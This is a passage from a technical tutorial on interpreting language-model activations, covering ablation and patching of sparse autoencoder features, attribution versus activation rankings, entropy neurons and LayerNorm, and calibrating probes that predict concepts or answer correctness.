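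Zero is a natural baseline for most SAE features because they are usually inactive. But if a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, and that alone may change the output. The mean is closer to ordinary values, but setting several activations to their means can produce a combination that is just as unnatural. For example, if one feature is active on French text and another on German text, setting both to their means makes them weakly active at the same time.

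Zero ablation and mean ablation make nearly the same change on tokens where a rarely active feature is active. If a feature has the value 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.1. On the tokens where it is active, zero ablation subtracts 10 times the feature's direction and mean ablation subtracts 9.9 times. On the other 99%, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation adds 0.1 times the direction.

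Patching keeps each value realistic, since the model produced it on a real text, but it is better at finding features that distinguish two texts than features they share. Suppose we compare "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", and a feature for famous buildings has a value of 4 on both. Patching that feature from one text to the other changes nothing, even if the model depends on it to complete both. Patching a feature specific to the Eiffel Tower would have an effect.

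Attribution scores that agree well with patching may not agree well with ablation. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared attribution scores with direct interventions in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The rank correlation with patching was 0.84 across 1,000 features. It was only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, and the latter was not clearly above zero. The ablation comparisons probably used far fewer features, since a correlation of 0.36 with the reported p-value of 0.01 implies about 50.

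Ablation rankings can also change from one SAE to another when massive activations dominate the stream, as they did in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Ranking by activation and ranking by attribution

Templeton and colleagues compared the two rankings in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model had to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and F was the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured the change in F.

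The five features with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which fit the steps needed to find the answer. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the largest attributions.

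To check that the effects were specific to the question, "Scaling Monosemanticity" also tested a prompt asking for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, now on the output "Boston", while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. So a feature's importance depends on which output you measure.

Templeton and colleagues call the first prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens in place of "Albany", the top features were sometimes just related to trivia questions or place names. Across their case studies, the correlation between attribution and ablation effects was 0.8, which supports their use of attribution to narrow down the features before ablating them.

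### Why observed activations do not determine an effect

Researchers often select features whose activations correlate with a behaviour on ordinary texts, then ablate them or steer with them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such observations do not in general determine what ablating or steering will do.

Suppose three texts give the stream vectors (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1), and F is 1, 2 and 3. These data fit F = x₁. They also fit F = x₁ + 5(x₂ − 1) and F = x₁ − 5(x₂ − 1), because x₂ is 1 on every text and so the added term is zero. Every correlation, significance test or probe computed from the data is therefore the same for all three functions. But if we steer by 1 along (0.6, 0.8), F rises by 0.6 under the first function, rises by 4.6 under the second and falls by 3.4 under the third.

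The general proof uses the same construction in many dimensions. It adds a term to F that varies only along a direction perpendicular to all differences between the observed activation vectors. The term is zero on every observed text, but if an intervention moves the stream partly along that direction, the term can change the intervention's effect by any amount, so the observations determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

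The proof assumes that nothing besides the data rules out the alternative functions. Anyone with the model's weights knows which function it computes and can calculate the gradient, so the practical conclusion is to use the gradient.

Guo and colleagues also measured how much of a typical steering vector lies outside the observed differences, and the median share was close to 100%. The small size of their prompt groups makes this less surprising. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and the groups used for evaluation had at most 11 prompts each. Eleven vectors differ along at most ten dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds or thousands at every position.

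Even if texts vary in every direction, a probe's slope can differ from the effect of an intervention. Guo and colleagues split the gap into three terms, which simple cases can illustrate:

- The response may be curved. If F jumps from 0 to 10 as an activation goes from 2 to 3, and every text has an activation of either 1 or 4, a straight line through the data has a slope of 3.3. The actual slope at both 1 and 4 is zero.
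- Features may vary together. If two features always have the same value and only the second affects F, a probe on the first finds a strong relationship, but changing the first alone does nothing.
- A feature may be active exactly where the model is sensitive to it. If it is at 10 on one text in ten, with a slope of 0.5 there and zero elsewhere, its average contribution is 0.5. Multiplying its average activation of 1 by the average slope of 0.05 gives only 0.05. This term matters for ablation, where the size of the change varies between texts, but it is zero for steering by a fixed amount.

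### How well gradients predict interventions

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on four models, each with one residual-stream SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, finding antonyms, continuing patterns and simple arithmetic. F was the log-probability of the answer. They first selected features with FDFI, a statistical method for ranking features by their importance for predicting the output, accounting for correlations between them. They then compared two predictions of an intervention's effect, one from the gradient and one from a linear probe that reads the feature's direction at the last token.

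Their opening example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranked first hardly changed the probability, while zeroing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation changed the stream four times as much. The gradient came close to predicting both results. The 23rd feature suppressed the right answer on this prompt, since removing its positive activation made that answer more likely. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

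| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Ablation effect of attribution's features minus that of FDFI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.290 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | −0.209 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 1.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.206 |

The second column compares the slopes for steering at the last token, where a typical probe exaggerated the effect by a factor of 20 to 35. The next two columns cover ablations of single features that changed the output at all. The gradient had the right sign in 91% to 97% of these cases, and the probe in only 17% to 35%.

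A coin toss would score 50%. Part of the reason for the probe's result is that Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution but a negligible predicted effect. It would be useful to know how often the probe was right when it did predict an effect. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided missing effects from earlier tokens, but still exaggerated the effects overall.

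Gradient predictions also become less accurate as steering steps get larger. They matched the effects of very small steps almost exactly. For steps as large as the feature's maximum activation, they nearly always had the right sign. At five times the maximum, the actual effect per unit of steering differed from the gradient by more than half for most features. Many steering experiments use multiples of this size, so a gradient taken at the ordinary activation is of little use for predicting their results.

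For the last column, each method selected up to ten features per task, and Guo and colleagues ablated each method's features together on new prompts. In every model and task, ablating the features selected by attribution had a larger effect than ablating those selected by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. Attribution's features also had larger effects than FDFI's in three models, but smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B. Statistical selection can therefore work well, but one has to run the intervention to know whether it has.

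*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tended to steer about equally well, so a short list of top scores can leave out useful features.

### Features that detect and features that steer

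A feature can respond reliably to a word without making the model write it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures these two properties separately. Both measures start by projecting the feature's decoder direction onto the logits and taking the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens on this list. For the output score, the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," while a large multiple of the feature's direction is added to the stream. The score is the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, weighted by its rank. Because the weight is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, a score of 0.8 means the token's probability rose by about 80 percentage points.

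One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

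Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of each model, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. The few features that scored highly on both often promoted a word that follows the one they detect, such as "lenses" after "contact". Both scores depend on the tokens that a feature promotes directly, so features in the middle layers may still be important despite their low scores.

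Removing the features with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the total, clearly improved steering, while removing the same number at random did not. This test is somewhat circular because it counts how often the generated text contains tokens from the same list used to calculate the output score.

AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for concept, fluency and following instructions, is a more independent test. In earlier work, SAE steering scored 0.191 and 0.140 in two layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues filtered features by output score and reached 0.546 and 0.470, which they report as a two- to threefold improvement. But their own unfiltered runs already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for a factor of about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features did not pass the filter. Asking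 for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

The distinction is still useful for choosing a feature. Monitoring whether a text mentions something requires a feature that responds to it reliably. If the goal is to change what the model writes, the feature's direction has to affect the output, which its activations predict poorly.

### How often a feature is active

Sarkar and Deka examined whether features that are active on many tokens are more important than rarely active ones, using 20 SAEs of four types. They call a feature causal if its average attribution, ignoring sign, is high, so "causal" here refers to an estimate rather than a measured ablation effect.

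In three of the four types, including ordinary ReLU SAEs, features that were active less often were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. This is surprising because a rarely active feature has many zeros in its average. TopK SAEs were the exception, with a correlation of +0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute this exception to the rule that keeps only the k largest values, which links how often a feature is active to how large its activations are. The attribution score depends on both. Over all 20 SAEs the correlation was 0.24, well short of the 0.70 they had predicted, but this figure mixes opposite patterns and is a poor guide for any particular SAE.

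They also compared SAEs of different widths on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. When the width increased from about 16,000 features to a million, the number of features that were ever noticeably active grew by a factor of 15.6, but the number above a fixed attribution threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35. A randomly chosen active feature is therefore less likely to have a large attribution in the wider SAE. This result depends on the threshold, because with a threshold a tenth as high, the number of features above it grew by a factor of 21, more than the number of active features did.

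### Matching features that do nothing when removed

Researchers sometimes conclude that an SAE has found a known concept solely because a feature's decoder direction closely matches the concept's direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this inference in a toy network that represents 22 concepts in 8 dimensions, where the correct directions are known. For each concept, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar direction, ignoring sign, and then presented the concept alone.

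In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but two of these features were never active when their concept was present. Removing them had no effect because their value was already zero. In a deliberately worse SAE, 3 of 18 matching features were inactive in the same way. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 77%, which comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 features were inactive. Only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 test, so the 77% describes the closest available features, most of which were poor matches.

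The two failures in the good SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999 in absolute value. The toy network had placed pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for each pair. Both concepts in a pair match the feature's direction, ignoring sign, but the feature responds to only one of them because its activation can't be negative.

Such a feature can still be useful for steering. Subtracting its direction moves the network towards the concept it doesn't respond to, and in Bal's experiments this worked with little effect on other concepts. An ablation that does nothing can therefore mean that the feature was inactive, not that its direction has no influence. Reporting the activation next to every ablation effect helps readers tell the two cases apart.

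Bal also examined an SAE for GPT-2 small. Of 83 concepts, 7 had a closely matching feature, and one of those features was never active on its concept. The same problem can evidently occur in a real language model, but 7 features are too few to estimate how often.

### When a larger activation has a larger effect

For a single feature and a single output, the estimated effect is proportional to the activation as long as the slope stays about the same. This is why the Arabic feature in the one-layer transformer had larger effects where it was more active. In a deeper model, effects are most likely to grow with activation in the last few layers, for features that promote a fixed set of tokens. In earlier layers, the slope often depends on the text, as Hoang and colleagues found.

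The size of an activation also limits its effect. If the gradient has length 0.5 and the decoder direction has length 1, the slope is between -0.5 and 0.5, so a feature with an activation of 0.1 contributes at most about 0.05 in either direction. You can therefore often ignore a single very weak activation.

Ranking features by activation is an unreliable way to rank them by their effect on the output, but it is better than guessing. In the Kobe Bryant example, at least 162 features were active, and the ten most active included three of the ten with the largest ablation effects. Ten active features picked at random would be expected to include fewer than one.

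To test whether the size of a feature's activation indicates its effect on the output F, one can remove the feature on texts that span its range of activations and plot the change in F against the activation. If the points lie close to a straight line through zero, larger activations have larger effects on F. If similar activations have very different effects, or effects of opposite signs, one needs the gradient or an ablation for each text.

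## Judging confidence from activations

People who read a large activation as high confidence may mean any of three probabilities. We can sometimes calculate or estimate these probabilities from activations, but none of them is an activation value.

| Probability | Example | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| that the model assigns to the next token | the model gives "Sydney" 90% | apply softmax to the logits |
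| that a concept is present, given a feature's value | 99% of texts on which a feature exceeds 5 are about Australian cities | count on labelled texts |
| that the model's answer is correct | the model answers 70% of such questions correctly | compare its answers with known solutions |

All three can apply to the same text and differ widely. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Sydney" a probability of 90% while a very reliable feature for Australian cities is strongly active, even though the answer is wrong. Another model might reliably answer "Canberra" but give the first token of that name a probability of only 50%, because the answer could also begin with "The". *Bag of Dims* claims that magnitude encodes confidence, but this would need to be tested against a specific one of these probabilities.

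### Softmax after the final normalisation

A single logit doesn't determine a probability. For any two tokens A and B, softmax gives

P(A) / P(B) = e^(logit of A − logit of B)

A token with a logit of 12 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with a logit of 10, and as likely as another token with a logit of 12.

The final normalisation also affects these logit differences, because it removes the length of the final state. For example, a model might have two vocabulary tokens with unembedding rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a final state of (3, 1, 0). RMSNorm with gains of 1 divides this state by its root mean square, √(10/3) ≈ 1.83, which gives (1.64, 0.55, 0). The logits then differ by 1.10, so the top token gets about 75%. A state ten times as long, (30, 10, 0), gives the same 75%.

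If the third coordinate rises from 0 to 6, the root mean square becomes 3.92, the normalised state is (0.77, 0.26, 1.53), and the logits differ by only 0.51. The top token's probability falls to about 62%. The third coordinate is now the largest in the final state, but the unembedding gives it no weight, so its only effect is to flatten the distribution through the normalisation, leaving the ranking of the tokens unchanged.

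### Neurons that lower confidence

Some neurons in real models work in this way. They are called entropy neurons, after the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

In the example, the entropy rises from 0.56 to 0.66 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two tokens.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Entropy neurons sit in the last MLP and have unusually large output weights, yet projecting those weights onto the vocabulary gives nearly the same small score for every token. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training would probably have shrunk them if they did nothing. Stolfo and colleagues split the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to each. About the last dozen of the 768 directions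 have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these.

They then compared two effects of ablating a neuron, which here means setting it to its average activation. The total effect is the resulting change in the model's loss, and the direct effect is the change when the final LayerNorm's divisor is held at its original value. In the example, the third coordinate's 6 could come from a neuron with activation 3 and output weights (0, 0, 2). If that neuron's average activation is zero, ablating it raises the top token's probability from 62% to 75%. With the divisor held at 3.92, ablating it changes nothing, so the direct effect is zero. In GPT-2 Small, the two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the direct effect was much smaller than the total for six entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2,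 Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

A larger activation of an entropy neuron therefore usually means less confidence in the next token. This holds only if the neuron's contribution lengthens the stream. If the third coordinate is already −8, adding 6 brings it to −2, which shortens the stream and raises the top token's probability from 60% to 72%. Entropy neurons share a small set of directions, so they could partly cancel each other in this way.

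Stolfo and colleagues tested entropy neurons on passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repetition, where GPT-2 Small predicts the second half with high confidence. During the repetition, they capped individual neurons at their average activation in the first half. For one neuron, this reduced the entropy by up to 70%. For two others, it slightly raised the entropy, which cancellation might explain. When they disabled three attention heads that detect repetition, the strongest neuron's activation fell almost to its first-half level. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) cites this link as a reason to investigate whether entropy neurons also regulate how much a model copies from its context.

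Lowering a model's confidence can reduce its loss, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose there are two tokens and a neuron lowers the probability of the top one from 99% to 90%. This raises the loss by 0.095 nats if the top token is correct and lowers it by 2.3 nats if it is wrong, so it lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong more than about 4% of the time. The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small similarly increases the loss slightly on correct predictions and prevents very high losses on wrong ones, for instance when the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes" but the text continues differently.

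Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia-410M is another example of how a sign can mislead, because it lowers the model's confidence while suppressing common tokens. One might expect it to promote them, since an uncertain model's predictions tend to resemble the overall frequencies of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its distribution closer to the actual frequencies.

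Chat models differ in confidence from the base models they come from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference. But that comparison used only the weights, so the same neuron could still have a higher activation in one model than in the other.

### Removing LayerNorm

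If entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) could test this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* because they had removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced division by each vector's standard deviation with division by a constant, one normalisation at a time, and kept training the model so it could adapt. Excluding text that contained unfamiliar control characters, the final loss was at most about 0.1 nats above that of the best comparison model.

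In the example, a constant divisor of 1.83 would keep the top token at 75%, however large the third coordinate became. GPT-2 Medium behaved the same way. In the original model, setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their averages reduced the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, doing the same changed neither. The three neurons still had long output weights that affected all logits about equally, so someone who looked only at the weights would have wrongly identified them as entropy neurons.

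The version without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original's error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is probably 0.019. Disabled entropy neurons only partly explain the overconfidence. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three entropy neurons in a model that kept LayerNorm reproduced the entropy of the version without it, but the losses still differed by 0.06 nats.

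The result for GPT-2 XL, the largest model, is unclear. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the three neurons had the opposite effect in this model than in the smaller ones, but they describe the GPT-2 XL effect as a rise in confidence, which is also what a fall in entropy means. Either way, the direction of the effect is worth measuring in each model.

Normalisation matters for ordinary units too. Researchers often estimate a component's contribution to a logit by holding the normalisation divisor fixed. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that this estimate was off by about half the size of the actual change on average, and that the error was zero without LayerNorm.

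### From a feature's value to the probability of a concept

To turn a feature's activation into a probability that its concept is present, one needs labelled texts and the base rate, which is how common the concept is. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of texts with the concept (the hit rate h) and on 2% of texts without it (the false alarm rate f). If the base rate is b, Bayes' rule gives

P(concept | active) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

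If the base rate is 1%, 100 of 10,000 texts contain the concept, and the feature is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 198 of the 9,900 texts without the concept, so only 90 of its 288 activations, or 31%, are correct. If the base rate is 20%, 92% of the same feature's activations are correct, even though the activations themselves are no different.

One can use the exact value in the same way. The odds of the concept are its probability divided by the probability that it is absent, and

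odds after seeing the value = odds before × (how common the value is with the concept / how common it is without)

A larger value means a higher probability only where the ratio in brackets rises with the value. The Arabic feature's specificity rose with its value, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose a residual-stream coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 on texts with a concept, and with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 on the rest. If half of the texts have the concept, a value of 4 gives a ratio of about 7 and an 88% probability that the concept is present. At a value of 8, the ratio is about 0.035 and the probability is 3%, because values that large come mostly from the wider distribution.

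In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) calculated such probabilities for the residual-stream coordinates and SAE features of Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They estimated how each unit's values are distributed for several concepts, such as the topics of news articles, and used Bayes' rule to find the probability of each concept given a value. To remove a concept from the model, they multiplied each unit's value by one minus that probability. If the value is 5 and the probability is 60%, the value becomes 2. This method increased the model's perplexity less than the others they compared.

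The calculation treats all concepts as equally common. This suits a dataset with the same number of articles on each topic, but it would greatly overstate the probability of a rare concept in ordinary text. The probabilities also add up to 1 over the listed concepts, even for a text about none of them.

Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how well a unit's values distinguish the concepts, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. On news topics, the average was 0.37 for Gemma's coordinates and 0.65 and 0.71 for the features of two SAEs. SAE features are easier to interpret by this measure, although it may favour rarely active features because the score automatically gives 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept. Many distributions still overlapped. The method also leaves a value unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from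 the concept's mean, since too few examples lie there for a reliable estimate. The probability can therefore be least certain when an activation is extremely large.

### Calibration when the data change

A linear probe combines many activations into a score by multiplying them with trained weights w and adding a bias:

score = w · x + b

A sigmoid turns the probe's score into a number between 0 and 1, which may not be a true probability. The probe is calibrated if its outputs match the observed frequencies of positive cases. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains that about 70% of the cases with an output near 0.7 should be positive if the probe is calibrated.

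Most studies of probes instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still be badly overconfident, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, tripling a probe's weights and bias turns a score of 1 into 3 and raises the sigmoid's output from 73% to 95%, but the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same.

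In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They describe the probes' raw outputs as "severely miscalibrated", probably because each probe had thousands of weights but only about 800 training examples. It could therefore separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones almost perfectly in training, and learn scores that were too extreme for new examples.

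There are two common corrections. Platt scaling fits a new sigmoid to the scores on separate labelled data, and isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. Neither can repair a poor ranking. To measure what remains, one can sort the cases into bins by the probe's output and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = average over all cases of |share of positives in the bin − average output in the bin|

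Mishra and colleagues used ten bins and about 100 test cases per model and writing style. With ten cases in a bin, even a perfectly calibrated output of 50% would typically differ from the observed share by about 12 percentage points. They mention 0.05 as the usual limit for good calibration, but their test is too small to confirm that a probe meets it.

Their comparison of different kinds of change is more reliable. AUROC fell by about 0.10 when they rewrote the questions in other styles, such as clinical notes or casual language. It fell by only 0.03 on new medical specialties, but by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions. Question format didn't explain the larger drop, so the probes had probably learned something specific to the original collection. A correction fitted on one collection therefore can't be relied on for another, because the scores may not mean the same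 thing there.

Calibration can fail when the base rate changes, even if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows this with two datasets that differ only in their base rates, 50% positives in one and 1% in the other. AUROC was the same for both, but precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, differed. Mishra and colleagues' test sets were half correct and half incorrect by design. If a probe's score of 90% is accurate on those sets, the odds that a case with that score is positive are 9 to 1. In a setting where only 5% of cases are positive, the odds are 19 times lower, so the same score means a probability of about 32%. This adjustment is valid only if nothing except the base rate has changed.

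SAE features don't solve the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable from a given text. The best features were about 80% accurate on the type of data used to select them, compared with about 90% for linear probes. Results varied greatly on other datasets, and some features did well where the probe failed. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a feature's value corresponds to a stable probability, but a feature whose accuracy changes this much can't have one calibration curve for all datasets.

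Linear probes and SAEs can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example in which the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. When there were more concepts than coordinates, both methods failed on the missing pair. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that long texts and conversations with several turns are also difficult for probes.

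### Predicting whether the model's answer is correct

Residual-stream vectors, often called hidden states, contain information about whether a model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after models with 7 to 70 billion parameters read a question but before they wrote anything. A linear probe trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Models that sometimes answered "I don't know" tended to do so when the probe's score was low.

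A similar probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted, before the model wrote a program, whether the program would pass its tests. Its average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length alone.

Such probes measure how far a hidden state extends along one direction, not its overall length. With weights (0.6, −0.8) and no bias, a probe gives the short vector (3, 1) a score of 1 and the much longer vector (30, 40) a score of −14. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that hidden states in Qwen3 models were longer when the model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly, and treats length as a coarse sign of reasoning effort. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found extremely large differences in length between model families and concludes that length reflects "representational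 energy rather than confidence".

A high AUROC may only show that a probe recognises difficult questions. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard problem, one of them correct. A predictor that gives 0.9 to every program for the easy problem and 0.1 to every program for the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 and is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose between two programs for the same problem.

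In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge with "Yes" or "No" whether each one was correct. Predictions of correctness carried over fairly well from one benchmark to another, largely because the predictors detected problems the model tended to fail. The predictors were much worse at ranking programs for the same problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports almost the reverse for hidden states early in a model's reasoning. After accounting for difficulty, these hidden states added little across questions but still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The two papers study different models and tasks, so the AUROC within questions is worth reporting each time.

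Campos and colleagues also predicted whether the model's "Yes" or "No" verdict on a program was right. The verdict is right, for example, when the model rejects a faulty program. None of the methods they tested on this task carried over reliably from one benchmark to the other. On new programming languages, the best method for Qwen3-Coder first searched for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, by copying parts of it from one example into another and checking whether the verdict changed as expected. A probe then read only that part, and the distance of its output from 50% served as the measure of confidence. This measure's AUROC was 0.09 higher than that of the probability the model gave its own verdict. Size does track correctness here, but it is the size of a trained score. The method's advantage didn't carry over consistently to gpt-oss-20b.

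Hidden states often add little to what the output already shows. Mishra and colleagues' probe did better than the entropy of the model's answers and the agreement between repeated answers, but only about as well as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the available output signals into one strong predictor. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

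Differences between answer logits can also be a good measure of confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov found that a confidence signal in the answer logits predicted whether a model was correct. Models that could decline to answer withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally. But output probabilities also need checking on new data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.14 when the test languages differed from those used for calibration.

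Evidence that probes give calibrated probabilities of a correct answer is weaker than evidence that they rank answers well. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes trained on 600 examples per domain and found that linear probes were consistently better calibrated than small neural networks, which overfitted. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) calls its probe "reasonably calibrated" and reports Brier scores from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. A Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, but it also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. If a model answers 86% of questions correctly, predicting 86% for every question already scores 0.120.

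A more direct target is the model's success rate on each question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model answer the same question 50 times and trains a probe to predict the share of correct answers. If 35 of the 50 are correct, the probe should output 0.7.

### Checking size with a calibration curve

An activation's size can be a good guide to confidence if the value measures a fixed unit or direction in one model and layer, the probability you want to estimate rises steadily with that value, and the new data resemble the data used to establish this relationship. A calibration curve tests the second condition, and plotting it again on the new data tests the third.

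To draw one for a feature, collect labelled texts from the setting where you want to use it, group them by the feature's value, and calculate how often the concept is present in each group. The results for 10,000 texts might look like this:

| Feature value | Texts | Texts with the concept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| above 0, up to 2 | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| above 2, up to 5 | 300 | 150 | 50% |
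| above 5 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

In this case, larger values indicate a higher probability, and the last column gives the confidence to report. If the share rose and then fell, or levelled off above 2, a value of 8 would not be better evidence than a value of 4.

The same procedure works for correctness, with correct answers in place of texts that contain the concept. It is best to choose the groups on one half of the data and calculate the shares on the other half. Shares from small groups are uncertain. A share of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 texts, but more than 9 points with 10 texts.

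The texts should also contain the concept about as often as it occurs in actual use. Adding extra positive examples to fill the upper groups makes the shares too high. In the table, a text with a value above 5 has 9 to 1 odds of containing the concept. If the concept's overall odds are ten times lower in actual use than in the sample, the odds for a text above 5 fall to 0.9 to 1, or a probability of 47%.
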